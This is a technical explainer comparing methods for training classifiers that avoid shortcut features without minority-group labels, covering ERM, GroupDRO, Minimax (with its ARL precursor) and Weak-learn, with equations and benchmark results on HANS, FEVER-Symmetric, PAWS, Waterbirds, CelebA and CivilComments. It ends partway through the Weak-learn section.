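# Robust training without minority labels: Minimax, Weak-learn, CNC and RNF compared with methods that use such labels

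## Shortcuts, minority examples and the kinds of label a method may use

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as toxic and non-toxic comments. Developers train it on examples whose labels they know and measure its accuracy on new examples. Many classifiers reach a high average accuracy but fail on one recognizable part of the data because they have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, give the example of cows and camels. If 90% of the cows in a training set stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand, a model can do well by classifying the background, but it will then mistake a cow on sand for a camel. The cow on sand is a minority example, one for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. All other examples are majority examples.

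Some methods correct a model's reliance on shortcuts with group labels, which record the class and shortcut feature of each example. These labels are expensive, and many datasets lack them. Four methods that train without them are Minimax, Weak-learn, Correct-N-Contrast (CNC) and Representation Neutralization for Fairness (RNF). *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compares all four with methods that have more information about the minority examples. Interpreting the comparison requires knowing what that extra information is and what ordinary training gets wrong.

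### Why ordinary training learns a shortcut

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ of a model $f_\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Each example has the same weight, $1/n$, so a feature that lowers the loss on most examples lowers the objective, even if it is unrelated to the task.

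MNLI, a dataset of about 430,000 sentence pairs, shows how this happens. Its task is natural language inference, in which the model must decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. The label was "entailment" in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so predicting "entailment" for all of these pairs would be right about 89% of the time. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against this shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis. A model can fit those 133 by learning a second shortcut based on negation while keeping the first.

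If 95 of 100 pairs with high word overlap are entailments, the overlap rule has an average accuracy of 95% but an accuracy of 0% on the five minority pairs. A model that tracked who does what to whom could raise average accuracy by at most five points, and it would have to learn a good deal of syntax to do so.

The loss behaves in the same way. Suppose the model uses only the overlap, so it gives "entailment" the same probability $p$ for all 100 pairs. Its average loss is $-0.95\ln p-0.05\ln(1-p)$, which has a minimum of about 0.20 at $p=0.95$. At that point, each majority pair has a loss of about 0.05 and each minority pair about 3.00, but there are too few minority pairs to raise the average much.

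### Groups and the worst-group loss

An average over all examples hides the failure, so results have to be measured separately for different groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define a group $g=(y,a)$ as the examples that share one class $y$ and one value $a$ of the shortcut feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. For MNLI, they used three classes and the presence or absence of a negation word, which makes six groups. The smallest, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The definition needs both class and feature because, as Korakakis and colleagues point out, pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are majority examples in the class "contradiction" but minority examples in "entailment".

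The worst-group loss is the average loss within whichever group does worst:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Dividing each sum by the size $n_g$ of its group makes a group of 5 count as much as a group of 95. The matching evaluation measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

In the numerical case, the model must now minimize the larger of $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$. The best choice is $p=0.5$, which gives a loss of about 0.69 in both groups. The overlap is then useless as a predictor, so any further improvement has to come from another feature, such as word order.

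### GroupDRO

Group distributionally robust optimization, or GroupDRO, trains a model on the worst-group loss directly. It is the standard group-labelled method, meaning one that uses group labels to fit the model's parameters. Switching all the training to the worst group of the moment makes for unstable training, so the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and shifts the weights gradually. The weights sum to 1. One round goes as follows:

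1. Compute the current loss $L_g$ of each group.
2. Multiply each weight $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1 again. Groups with a high loss gain weight at the expense of the others.
3. Update the model by a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$.

In practice, the algorithm estimates these quantities from samples, and a run takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. With the losses from the numerical case (0.05 and 3.00), equal starting weights and $\eta_q=0.1$, the minority group's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.57 in one round. It would reach 0.95 after ten rounds if the model stayed fixed, but it grows more slowly as training reduces the group's loss.

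Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme that fixes the weights in advance, in inverse proportion to group size. Its worst-group accuracy came within about three points of GroupDRO's on one of their image datasets and about six on the other. On MNLI, however, it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for GroupDRO. Some groups are harder to fit than others, and group size does not indicate which.

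Group labels alone do not guarantee the gain. Large networks can fit every training example, including those from minority groups, which brings the worst-group training loss close to zero and leaves GroupDRO nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. ERM and GroupDRO both classified practically all training images correctly in every group, and both scored 41.1% on the worst group at test time. GroupDRO did better only when a strong penalty on the size of the parameters kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly; it then scored 86.7%, compared with 37.8% for ERM. The numerical case above is therefore simplified, since a large model trained by ERM may classify its few minority training examples correctly by memorizing them and still fail on new ones.

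*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) treats GroupDRO as an upper bound on what one can expect without group labels. This gives a convenient measure, the share of the gap closed, which is a method's gain over ERM divided by GroupDRO's gain over ERM. If ERM scores 60%, GroupDRO 90% and another method 81%, that method has closed 70% of the gap. GroupDRO is a reference point rather than a strict upper bound, because a low worst-group loss on the training data does not guarantee a low one on new data.

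### Four kinds of information

Korakakis and colleagues divide the methods they compare into those that require prior information about minority and majority examples and those that do not. The first group is rather varied, so it is better to separate four cases.

The most demanding kind of label is a group label on every training example, which GroupDRO requires. Liu and colleagues note that for toxic comments, someone has to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. The labels need not be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, which raised the number of groups from 4 to 64. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, which was still about twice that of ERM.

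Some methods need group labels only on validation data, which is a smaller demand. Validation data are the examples developers hold back from training and use to choose settings such as the learning rate or the number of training epochs. JTT, the method from *Just Train Twice*, trains one model by ERM, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Neither stage uses group labels, but developers need them on a small validation set to choose the settings with the best worst-group result. Korakakis and colleagues list JTT among the methods that require prior information, although its training requires none.

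A developer may also have a description of the shortcut but no labels on individual examples. Methods that rely on such a description are called known-shortcut methods. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) deals with fact-checking data in which the claim alone is often enough to predict the label. It builds an auxiliary model, a second model that steers the training of the main one, and gives it only the claim, without the evidence. The main model then learns less from examples that the auxiliary model already predicts well. Writing a description takes far less work than making thousands of annotations, but Korakakis and Vlachos (2023) object in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training* that it requires knowledge of the particular dataset, which is not always available. It also can't protect against a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

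In text data, once someone has described a shortcut that a program can detect, labeling the groups in the whole training set takes almost no extra work. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, obtained their group labels for MNLI by searching each hypothesis for four words (*nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*). A label-free method therefore saves the most work where the shortcut is unknown or where only a person can recognize it.

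In the last case, the method is label-free, meaning that it trains without group labels or a description of the shortcut. It may still use group labels for tuning, so "label-free" refers only to training. Checking whether any of these methods worked requires either group labels on the test data or a test set built around a known shortcut.

### The six test sets

Three of the tests are separate datasets used to evaluate models trained on ordinary language data. They measure out-of-distribution accuracy (accuracy on data where the shortcut fails) rather than in-distribution accuracy (accuracy on data like the training data).

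HANS, by McCoy and colleagues, is a test set for models trained on MNLI. In each of its sentence pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The minority examples are the half of the pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" paired with "The lawyer visited the doctors".

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces FEVER-Symmetric, a test set for models trained on FEVER. FEVER pairs claims with evidence, and claims containing phrases like "did not" tend to have the label "refutes". FEVER-Symmetric pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence. Its minority examples are the pairs in which the claim's wording suggests the wrong label.

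*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests models trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a dataset for recognizing paraphrases. About 80% of the QQP pairs that have the same words in a different order are paraphrases. The minority examples are pairs that have the same words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York".

The other three datasets come with group labels, and the usual measure is worst-group accuracy.

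Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The minority examples are the birds whose background doesn't match their type. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

The task in CelebA is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. The minority examples are photographs of blond men, which make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

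In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity. The comments and their identity annotations come from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The minority examples are harmless comments that mention an identity. For its version of the dataset, *WILDS* (2020) reports the worst accuracy over 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels.

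ERM leaves a wide gap on all six tests. The figures below for the three language tests are from Korakakis and Vlachos, who used the language model BERT-base, and those for the other three tests are from the CNC paper by Zhang and colleagues.

| Training data | ERM, ordinary accuracy (%) | Harder measure | ERM, harder measure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | HANS | 62.6 |
| FEVER | 85.7 | FEVER-Symmetric | 55.1 |
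| QQP | 90.8 | PAWS | 36.0 |
| Waterbirds | 97.3 | worst group | 62.6 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | worst group | 47.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 | worst group | 58.6 |

The HANS and PAWS figures in the last column combine accuracy on examples where the overlap rule is right with accuracy on examples where it is wrong. HANS contains equal numbers of each, so a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%. If the ERM model gets every pair right where the rule holds, its 62.6% means only about 25% on the minority. In the QQP part of PAWS, 31.3% of pairs are paraphrases, so a model that calls everything a paraphrase would score not far below ERM's 36.0%. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports accuracy on paraphrases and non-paraphrases separately. A single accuracy figure for one of these sets can also rise because the model predicts "entailment" or "paraphrase" less often, even if it hasn't learned to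 use word order.

CivilComments has a different weakness. ERM's worst group in *WILDS* was toxic comments that mention the smaller religions, rather than harmless comments that mention an identity. ERM also did worse on toxic comments in general, which are rare in the data. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally often, with no information about identities, raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2%. GroupDRO scores 69.8% in the CNC paper's experiments. The two set-ups differ, but a label-free method that matches GroupDRO on this dataset may have done little more than correct for the rarity of toxic comments.

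Minimax, by Korakakis and Vlachos, trains a small auxiliary network alongside the main model to put more weight on examples where the main model's loss is high. Weak-learn, from *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), combines the predictions of a small, weak model with those of the main model during training, so that the main model learns mostly from the examples the weak one gets wrong. CNC finds examples that share a class but get different predictions from an ERM model, and trains a new model to give them similar internal features. RNF keeps the features of a trained model and retrains only the final classifier, using the averaged features of examples that share a class but differ in the shortcut.

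## Minimax: a second network that raises the weight of hard examples

GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and it needs group labels to compute each group's loss. Minimax uses the losses of individual examples instead. A model that has learned a shortcut does badly where the shortcut fails, so a high loss suggests that an example belongs to the minority. Korakakis and Vlachos checked this on MNLI. They sorted training pairs with high word overlap into entailments and non-entailments by hand and compared their average losses during training. Most of the entailments had low losses, and most of the high losses came from non-entailments.

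The method trains two networks together. The learner $f_\theta$ is the classifier that developers want to use. The auxiliary $g_\phi$ takes an example and its label and returns a weight between 0 and 1. Both networks share one objective and push it in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Training goes as follows:

1. Train the learner by ERM for three epochs (passes through the training data), so that it picks up the shortcuts.
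2. Draw a batch of examples and compute the auxiliary's weight and the learner's loss for each.
3. Change $\theta$ by a gradient step that lowers the weighted loss.
4. Change $\phi$ by a gradient step that raises it.
5. Return to step 2 with a new batch.

Korakakis and Vlachos train for ten epochs with 32 examples in a batch. The learner then classifies new inputs alone, without the auxiliary.

The auxiliary is tiny next to the learner, BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters. It has three layers and takes as input an average of GloVe vectors, published word representations of 300 numbers each. A final sigmoid function keeps its output between 0 and 1. Averaging discards word order, so "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" have the same representation. The auxiliary therefore can't do the task, but it can still learn which kinds of example have high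 losses, because it also receives the label. For example, if it receives separate averages for the premise and hypothesis, it can learn that examples with similar averages and the label "contradiction" have high losses.

### Why the weights need scaling

As written, the objective above has a useless solution. Losses are never negative, so the second network can maximize the weighted sum by setting every weight to 1. The learner then minimizes the unweighted sum of the losses, which is ERM.

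Korakakis and Vlachos therefore divide each output by the mean output of the batch and add a constant of 1:

$$w_i=\frac{g_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}g_\phi(x_j,y_j)}+1$$

The first term has a mean of 1 whatever the auxiliary's outputs are, so one weight can rise only if others fall. The weighted loss is therefore highest when the large weights are on the examples with high losses.

Suppose a batch of ten has nine easy examples with a loss of 0.1 each and one hard example with a loss of 2.0. Under ERM, the hard example contributes 2.0 of the total loss of 2.9, or 69%. Now suppose the auxiliary outputs 0.1 for each easy example and 0.9 for the hard one. The mean output is 0.18, so the scaled values are about 0.56 and 5, and the final weights are about 1.56 and 6. The easy examples together now contribute about 1.4 to the weighted loss and the hard one contributes 12, or 90% of the total.

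The added constant splits the learner's objective into two sums, the ordinary ERM loss and the loss under the scaled weights, so every example keeps at least half the average weight however extreme the auxiliary's outputs become. Without the constant, the hard example would account for 95% of the loss in this batch.

An auxiliary that could set each weight freely would go much further. With a fixed mean and no upper limit, the maximum puts all the weight on the single example with the highest loss. With a cap of $1/\alpha$ on each weight, it spreads the weight evenly over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses and gives the rest nothing. The result is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

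$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)=\max_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i=1,\ \ 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The CVaR is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. In the batch of ten, the average loss is 0.29, the CVaR for $\alpha=0.2$ is 1.05 (the mean of 2.0 and 0.1), and the CVaR for $\alpha=0.1$ is 2.0.

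If every group makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst-group loss, without any group labels. The bound may be far above the actual worst-group loss, however, since the worst 5% of examples need not be the minority group.

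Minimax sets no explicit cap on the weights, so a scaled weight in a batch of 32 could come close to 32. In practice, the auxiliary's small size keeps the weights moderate, because a small network gives similar weights to similar inputs. At the end of training on MNLI, the weights formed two clusters, and the individual weights that Korakakis and Vlachos report range from 1.13 to 3.69.

### Where the idea comes from

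Researchers in algorithmic fairness had already worked on the same problem, with demographic groups instead of shortcut groups. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered services that retrain on their own users' data. A group that gets poor results stops using the service, its share of the data shrinks, and the next model performs even worse for that group. The service often doesn't know which group each user belongs to.

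Hashimoto and colleagues minimized the highest loss that any reweighting of the data can produce, provided the reweighted data stay within a set distance of the original. A developer who knows a minimum size for the smallest group can set this distance so that the worst-case loss is at least as high as any group's loss. The calculation ignores examples with a loss below a threshold $\eta$, and each of the others contributes the square of its excess, $(\ell_i-\eta)^2$. CVaR also uses a threshold but doesn't square the excess. The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete system for tweets in two varieties of American English. Among users who typed tweets in African-American English, the minority variety, the median satisfaction score rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5.

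Any sufficiently large set of examples with high losses can dominate such an objective, whether or not the examples have anything in common. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, restricted it to sets that a simple function can pick out from the inputs and labels. They call such sets "computationally identifiable". In their method, ARL, a second network plays the part of that function. The learner and this network take turns to lower and raise a weighted loss, with weights

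$$\lambda_i = 1+n\cdot\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j}f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

Dividing by the mean is the same as multiplying by $n$ and dividing by the sum, so this is the Minimax formula, and the objective is also the same. Korakakis and Vlachos's method is in substance ARL applied to text, though they do not cite ARL. They use a pretrained language model as the learner and an auxiliary with hidden layers, whereas Lahoti and colleagues got the best results from a linear auxiliary on small tables of personal data. The resulting weights also look similar, since those in ARL clustered near 1 and near 4.

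The benefit of ARL varied across datasets in experiments by Lahoti and colleagues, who measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, ARL raised the AUC for the smallest demographic group from 0.875 under ERM to 0.942. A method that uses group labels to weight examples in inverse proportion to the size of their group and class reached 0.932. The gain on law-school data was small, from 0.824 to 0.832. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the AUC of the worst group fell from 0.674 to 0.658.

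Lahoti and colleagues link the failure on COMPAS partly to errors in its labels and partly to how hard its groups are to identify. A linear model could infer people's race from the other features and the label with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on the law-school data, but only 61% on COMPAS. Likewise, Minimax's auxiliary network can raise the weight of minority examples only if they share something that averaged word vectors and a label reveal.

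### Results on the three language tasks

Korakakis and Vlachos compared Minimax with ERM on MNLI, FEVER and QQP and on the matching test sets where the shortcuts fail. They also tested two altered versions of Minimax. One leaves out the added constant, so easy examples can lose almost all their weight. The other inverts the weights, so the examples that had the highest weights get the lowest.

| Accuracy (%) on | ERM | Minimax | Minimax without the constant | Minimax with inverted weights |
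|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 | 83.6 | 80.1 | 84.3 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 72.8 | 69.9 | 59.6 |
| FEVER | 85.7 | 85.4 | 81.7 | 85.5 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.1 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 53.2 |
| QQP | 90.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 90.6 |
| PAWS | 36.0 | 53.7 | 51.3 | 31.2 |

Minimax gains 10.2 points on HANS, 7.4 on FEVER-Symmetric and 17.7 on PAWS. It loses 0.8, 0.3 and 2.9 points of in-distribution accuracy, respectively. The Minimax figures are averages over five runs, and the out-of-distribution gains are far larger than the spread between runs.

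For HANS, Korakakis and Vlachos also give separate accuracies for entailments and non-entailments in three types of sentence pair. Averaged over the types, accuracy on the minority examples (the non-entailments) rises from 25.9% to 48.0%, while accuracy on the entailments falls from 99.2% to 95.5%. A model that merely answered "entailment" less often, at random, would lose as much on one half as it gained on the other, so the learner has become better at telling the two apart. The gain is uneven. In pairs whose hypothesis is a continuous stretch of the premise, accuracy on non-entailments goes from 15.7% to 52.4%. In those whose hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause, it only goes from 10.8% to 20.2%. (The separate figures for Minimax average 71.7% rather than 72.8%, so they probably come from a different set of runs.)

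The PAWS result is harder to interpret because it has no such breakdown. Most PAWS pairs are not paraphrases, so a model could gain all 17.7 points just by answering "paraphrase" less often.

A test with an artificial shortcut avoids this kind of doubt. Korakakis and Vlachos put a label in front of each MNLI hypothesis. In training, the label was correct with a set probability and otherwise random, and in testing it was always random. As they raised the probability, the ERM model's accuracy fell steeply, and the Minimax model's fell much less.

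Minimax also did well against methods that use more information. The highest HANS score from a known-shortcut method was 69.1%, 3.7 points below Minimax. On FEVER-Symmetric, however, the method with a claim-only auxiliary model from *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* reached 66.2%, 3.7 points above Minimax. Korakakis and Vlachos took these competing figures from the original papers rather than running the methods again. They included no group-labelled method, so their experiments can't show how much of the gap to such methods Minimax closes.

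The gains were smaller on data from other sources. When trained on SNLI, another inference dataset, and evaluated on seven further test sets, Minimax beat ERM on six, but only two of the gains exceeded one point (5.1 on the science questions of SciTail and 3.2 on a set about semantic roles). In question answering on SQuAD, Minimax lost 2.2 points on the ordinary test but gained about 3 on two versions with misleading sentences added to the text.

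### Which parts of the method matter

Inverting the auxiliary's weights lowered accuracy on HANS to 59.6%, below ERM, and left the models trained on SNLI 12 to 29 points below ERM on the seven other test sets. This is the best evidence that the auxiliary learns something useful, because inverting the weights would do little harm if the gains came only from longer training or from uneven weights of any kind.

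Leaving out the constant did not improve any of the six measures. In-distribution accuracy fell by another 3.5 to 4.1 points, and accuracy where the shortcut fails also fell slightly. The learner evidently still learns something about the task from easy examples.

Accuracy on HANS also depended on the length of the ERM stage. It was high after two or three epochs and lower after fewer or more. Korakakis and Vlachos attribute the lower accuracy to less informative losses for the auxiliary. This is plausible in both cases, since an untrained learner has high losses on all examples, and one that has fitted its training data has low losses even on the minority.

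They also tried auxiliaries with one to five hidden layers. As the auxiliary grew, accuracy on HANS rose up to a point, while accuracy on MNLI fell slightly at first and then more sharply. The largest auxiliaries tended to maximize every weight, which is useless. This is odd, because equal weights don't maximize the loss once the outputs are scaled. It would make sense if the auxiliary's update used the raw outputs, and the published algorithm does list the raw outputs in both updates.

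The weighted examples that Korakakis and Vlachos print are less convincing than these tests. The up-weighted pairs are what one would hope for, such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". But two of the four pairs listed as down-weighted entailments are not entailments. One pairs "The doctor was paid by the actor" with "The doctor paid the actor", and the other is the HANS pair about the doctors and the lawyer.

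### Larger models and later uses

Korakakis and Vlachos repeated the comparison with three learners of about 350 million parameters. Each cell of the table gives accuracy under ERM, then under Minimax.

| Learner | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.6 → 72.8 | 55.1 → 62.5 | 36.0 → 53.7 |
| BERT-large | 71.6 → 77.3 | 60.1 → 69.2 | 38.6 → 57.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 → 79.1 | 67.6 → 73.6 | 38.8 → 56.6 |
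| XLNet-large | 76.1 → 78.6 | 68.5 → 76.2 | 44.7 → 62.9 |

On HANS, the gain from Minimax shrinks from 10.2 points to 2.5 as the ERM model gets better. BERT-large trained with ERM comes within about a point of BERT-base trained with Minimax. On the other two test sets, the gains stay about the same size.

In *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Verma and Raithel (2024) added the auxiliary network to Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The task was to judge whether a statement follows from a clinical trial report. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.75. Faithfulness, which measures how often the model correctly changes its answer when an edit changes the meaning, rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Two other versions of the system, one of which also trained on altered statements, showed no gain in faithfulness. This is weak evidence that the method also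 works on much larger models.

In 2026, リドワーン, ラマダンティ and デヴィ, in *Mitigating Dataset Artifacts in NLI*, combined minimax training with contrast sets, which are examples rewritten by linguistic rules to expose reliance on surface patterns. They trained ELECTRA-small, a compact language model, on MNLI plus a small number of contrast examples, so that the minimax objective would concentrate on those examples. In the abstract, they report better accuracy on the contrast set and little change on the standard test, but give no figures. The added examples may account for much of the improvement. Someone also has to decide which patterns to rewrite, which requires some of the prior knowledge that Minimax was meant to avoid.

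### Can weights on single examples change the classifier?

One theoretical objection to robust optimization over single examples is that it may produce the same classifier as ERM. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argue this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They begin with the error rate, where each example has a loss of 0 or 1. A worst-case reweighting can only move weight onto the misclassified examples, so the worst-case loss depends on how many there are, not on which ones they are.

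Minimising CVaR can select a model that gets every minority example wrong. In the earlier example of 100 sentence pairs, 5 of which are minority pairs, the overlap rule makes 5 errors, all on the minority. Another model makes 6 errors, only one of them on the minority. For $\alpha=0.1$, the worst ten examples contain 5 errors for the overlap rule and 6 for the other model, so the overlap rule has the lower CVaR, 50% compared with 60%. However, its worst-group accuracy is 0%, while the other model's is 80%.

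Hu and colleagues prove related results for cross-entropy, which training uses instead of the error rate. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is fully known, some robust solution makes the same predictions as the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the most probable label for every input. With limited data and two classes, any stationary point of robust training is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. A steeper loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers without favouring any particular group.

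The result for unlimited data is less damaging than it sounds. When the full input determines the label, the most probable label for a cow on sand is "cow", so the Bayes-optimal classifier labels minority examples correctly. Shortcut learning happens when a model trained on limited data fails to reach that classifier.

The result for limited data assumes that each example's weight can vary freely, so that examples with the same loss get the same weight. In Minimax, a small auxiliary network computes the weight from the input and label. If contradictions with high overlap have high losses on average, all of them gain weight, including those the learner already gets right. Hu and colleagues recommend restricting the reweighting by assumptions about how the test data may differ from the training data. GroupDRO restricts it with group labels, and Minimax restricts it by keeping the auxiliary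 network small. The restriction weakens as the auxiliary grows, because a large enough network can weight every example separately.

Hashimoto and colleagues answer an early version of the objection by noting that the robust loss is still an upper bound on the worst-group loss, even when the bound is loose. The bound is tight when all members of a group have about the same loss. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) instead trains several models and draws one at random for each prediction. An example's expected error can then be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the distribution of errors matters again.

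### Do the weights still matter after long training?

Another objection to any method that works through weights is that their effect can fade as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after 1,000 epochs the share of images classified as dogs no longer depended on them. For each weighting, they labeled the test images by majority vote over nine runs. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of runs that had the same weights and differed only in their random starting point.

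The reason lies in what happens once a network classifies all its training data correctly. Let $z$ be the margin by which the score of the correct class exceeds that of the other. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ when $z$ is large. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

so a weight has the same effect as a fixed reduction of $\ln w$ in the margin. In the batch of ten, the hard example has 3.86 times the weight of the others, which corresponds to a reduction of 1.35. Further training keeps lowering the loss by increasing all the margins, and next to margins of 50 or 100 a shift of 1.35 hardly matters. For linear models, the decision boundary ends up where the distance to the nearest examples is greatest, and weights don't affect distances.

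Two later studies support this. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and reached broadly the same conclusion. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) found theoretically that weights affect how fast training converges for linear models on data they can separate.

Byrd and Lipton used fixed weights, but Minimax changes its weights at every step. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) cover changing weights in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss, each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights alter only the proportions of that combination. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable in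 this way fits every example exactly, so any weighting that drives the training loss to zero reaches the same parameters as ERM. Zhai and colleagues confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, on which ERM, fixed weights and GroupDRO all produced the same model. They extend the proof to very wide neural networks, provided that the weights settle at positive values and training continues indefinitely.

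GroupDRO belongs to the same class of methods, so by this argument it has no advantage over Minimax. The argument also fits the CelebA result of Sagawa and colleagues, in which GroupDRO beat ERM only when a strong penalty prevented a perfect fit to the training data.

Stopping early can preserve the effect of the weights, and Minimax stops after ten epochs. Byrd and Lipton's results are only limited evidence that this is early enough. When they fine-tuned BERT-base to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to disappear, but their dataset had only about 4,000 training pairs, so 100 epochs on it cover about as many examples as one epoch on MNLI. The test with inverted weights is better evidence. After the same amount of training, accuracy on HANS was 13.2 points lower with inverted weights than with ordinary Minimax, so the weights clearly still had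 an effect.

Regularization is the other way to preserve the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of this effect by keeping the margins from growing without limit, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. According to Zhai and colleagues, a penalty helps only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. Korakakis and Vlachos used weight decay, an L2-type penalty, but did not test how much of their gain depended on it. The effect of the weights therefore depends on the stopping time and the strength of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton leave open whether there is a principled way to choose either.

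## Weak-learn: training against the errors of a small model

Minimax keeps adjusting its auxiliary network throughout training. Weak-learn trains its auxiliary model first and then leaves it unchanged. *Learning from others' mistakes*, by Victor Sanh and colleagues, starts from the observation that a model with few parameters learns mostly shortcuts. Its errors should therefore point to the examples on which those shortcuts fail. Training has two stages:

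1. Train a small model on the whole training set by ERM, then freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
2. For each example, add the outputs of the small model and the main model, compute the loss on the sum, and update only the main model.

Developers then discard the small model and use the main model alone.

The main model is again BERT-base. The small model is TinyBERT, a pretrained language model with two layers and about 4 million parameters. Both train for three epochs on the same data. On MNLI, TinyBERT reaches 67% accuracy and an ordinary BERT-base reaches about 84%.

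### The product of experts

Each model outputs one logit per class, an unbounded score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Let $w_j$ and $m_j$ be the logits of the small and the main model for class $j$, and $p_w$ and $p_m$ the matching probabilities. The combined prediction is

$$p_e(j)=\text{softmax}(w+m)_j=\frac{p_w(j)\,p_m(j)}{\sum_k p_w(k)\,p_m(k)}$$

Adding logits has the same effect as multiplying probabilities and rescaling them, so this combination is called a product of experts. The loss is $-\ln p_e(y)$, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction.

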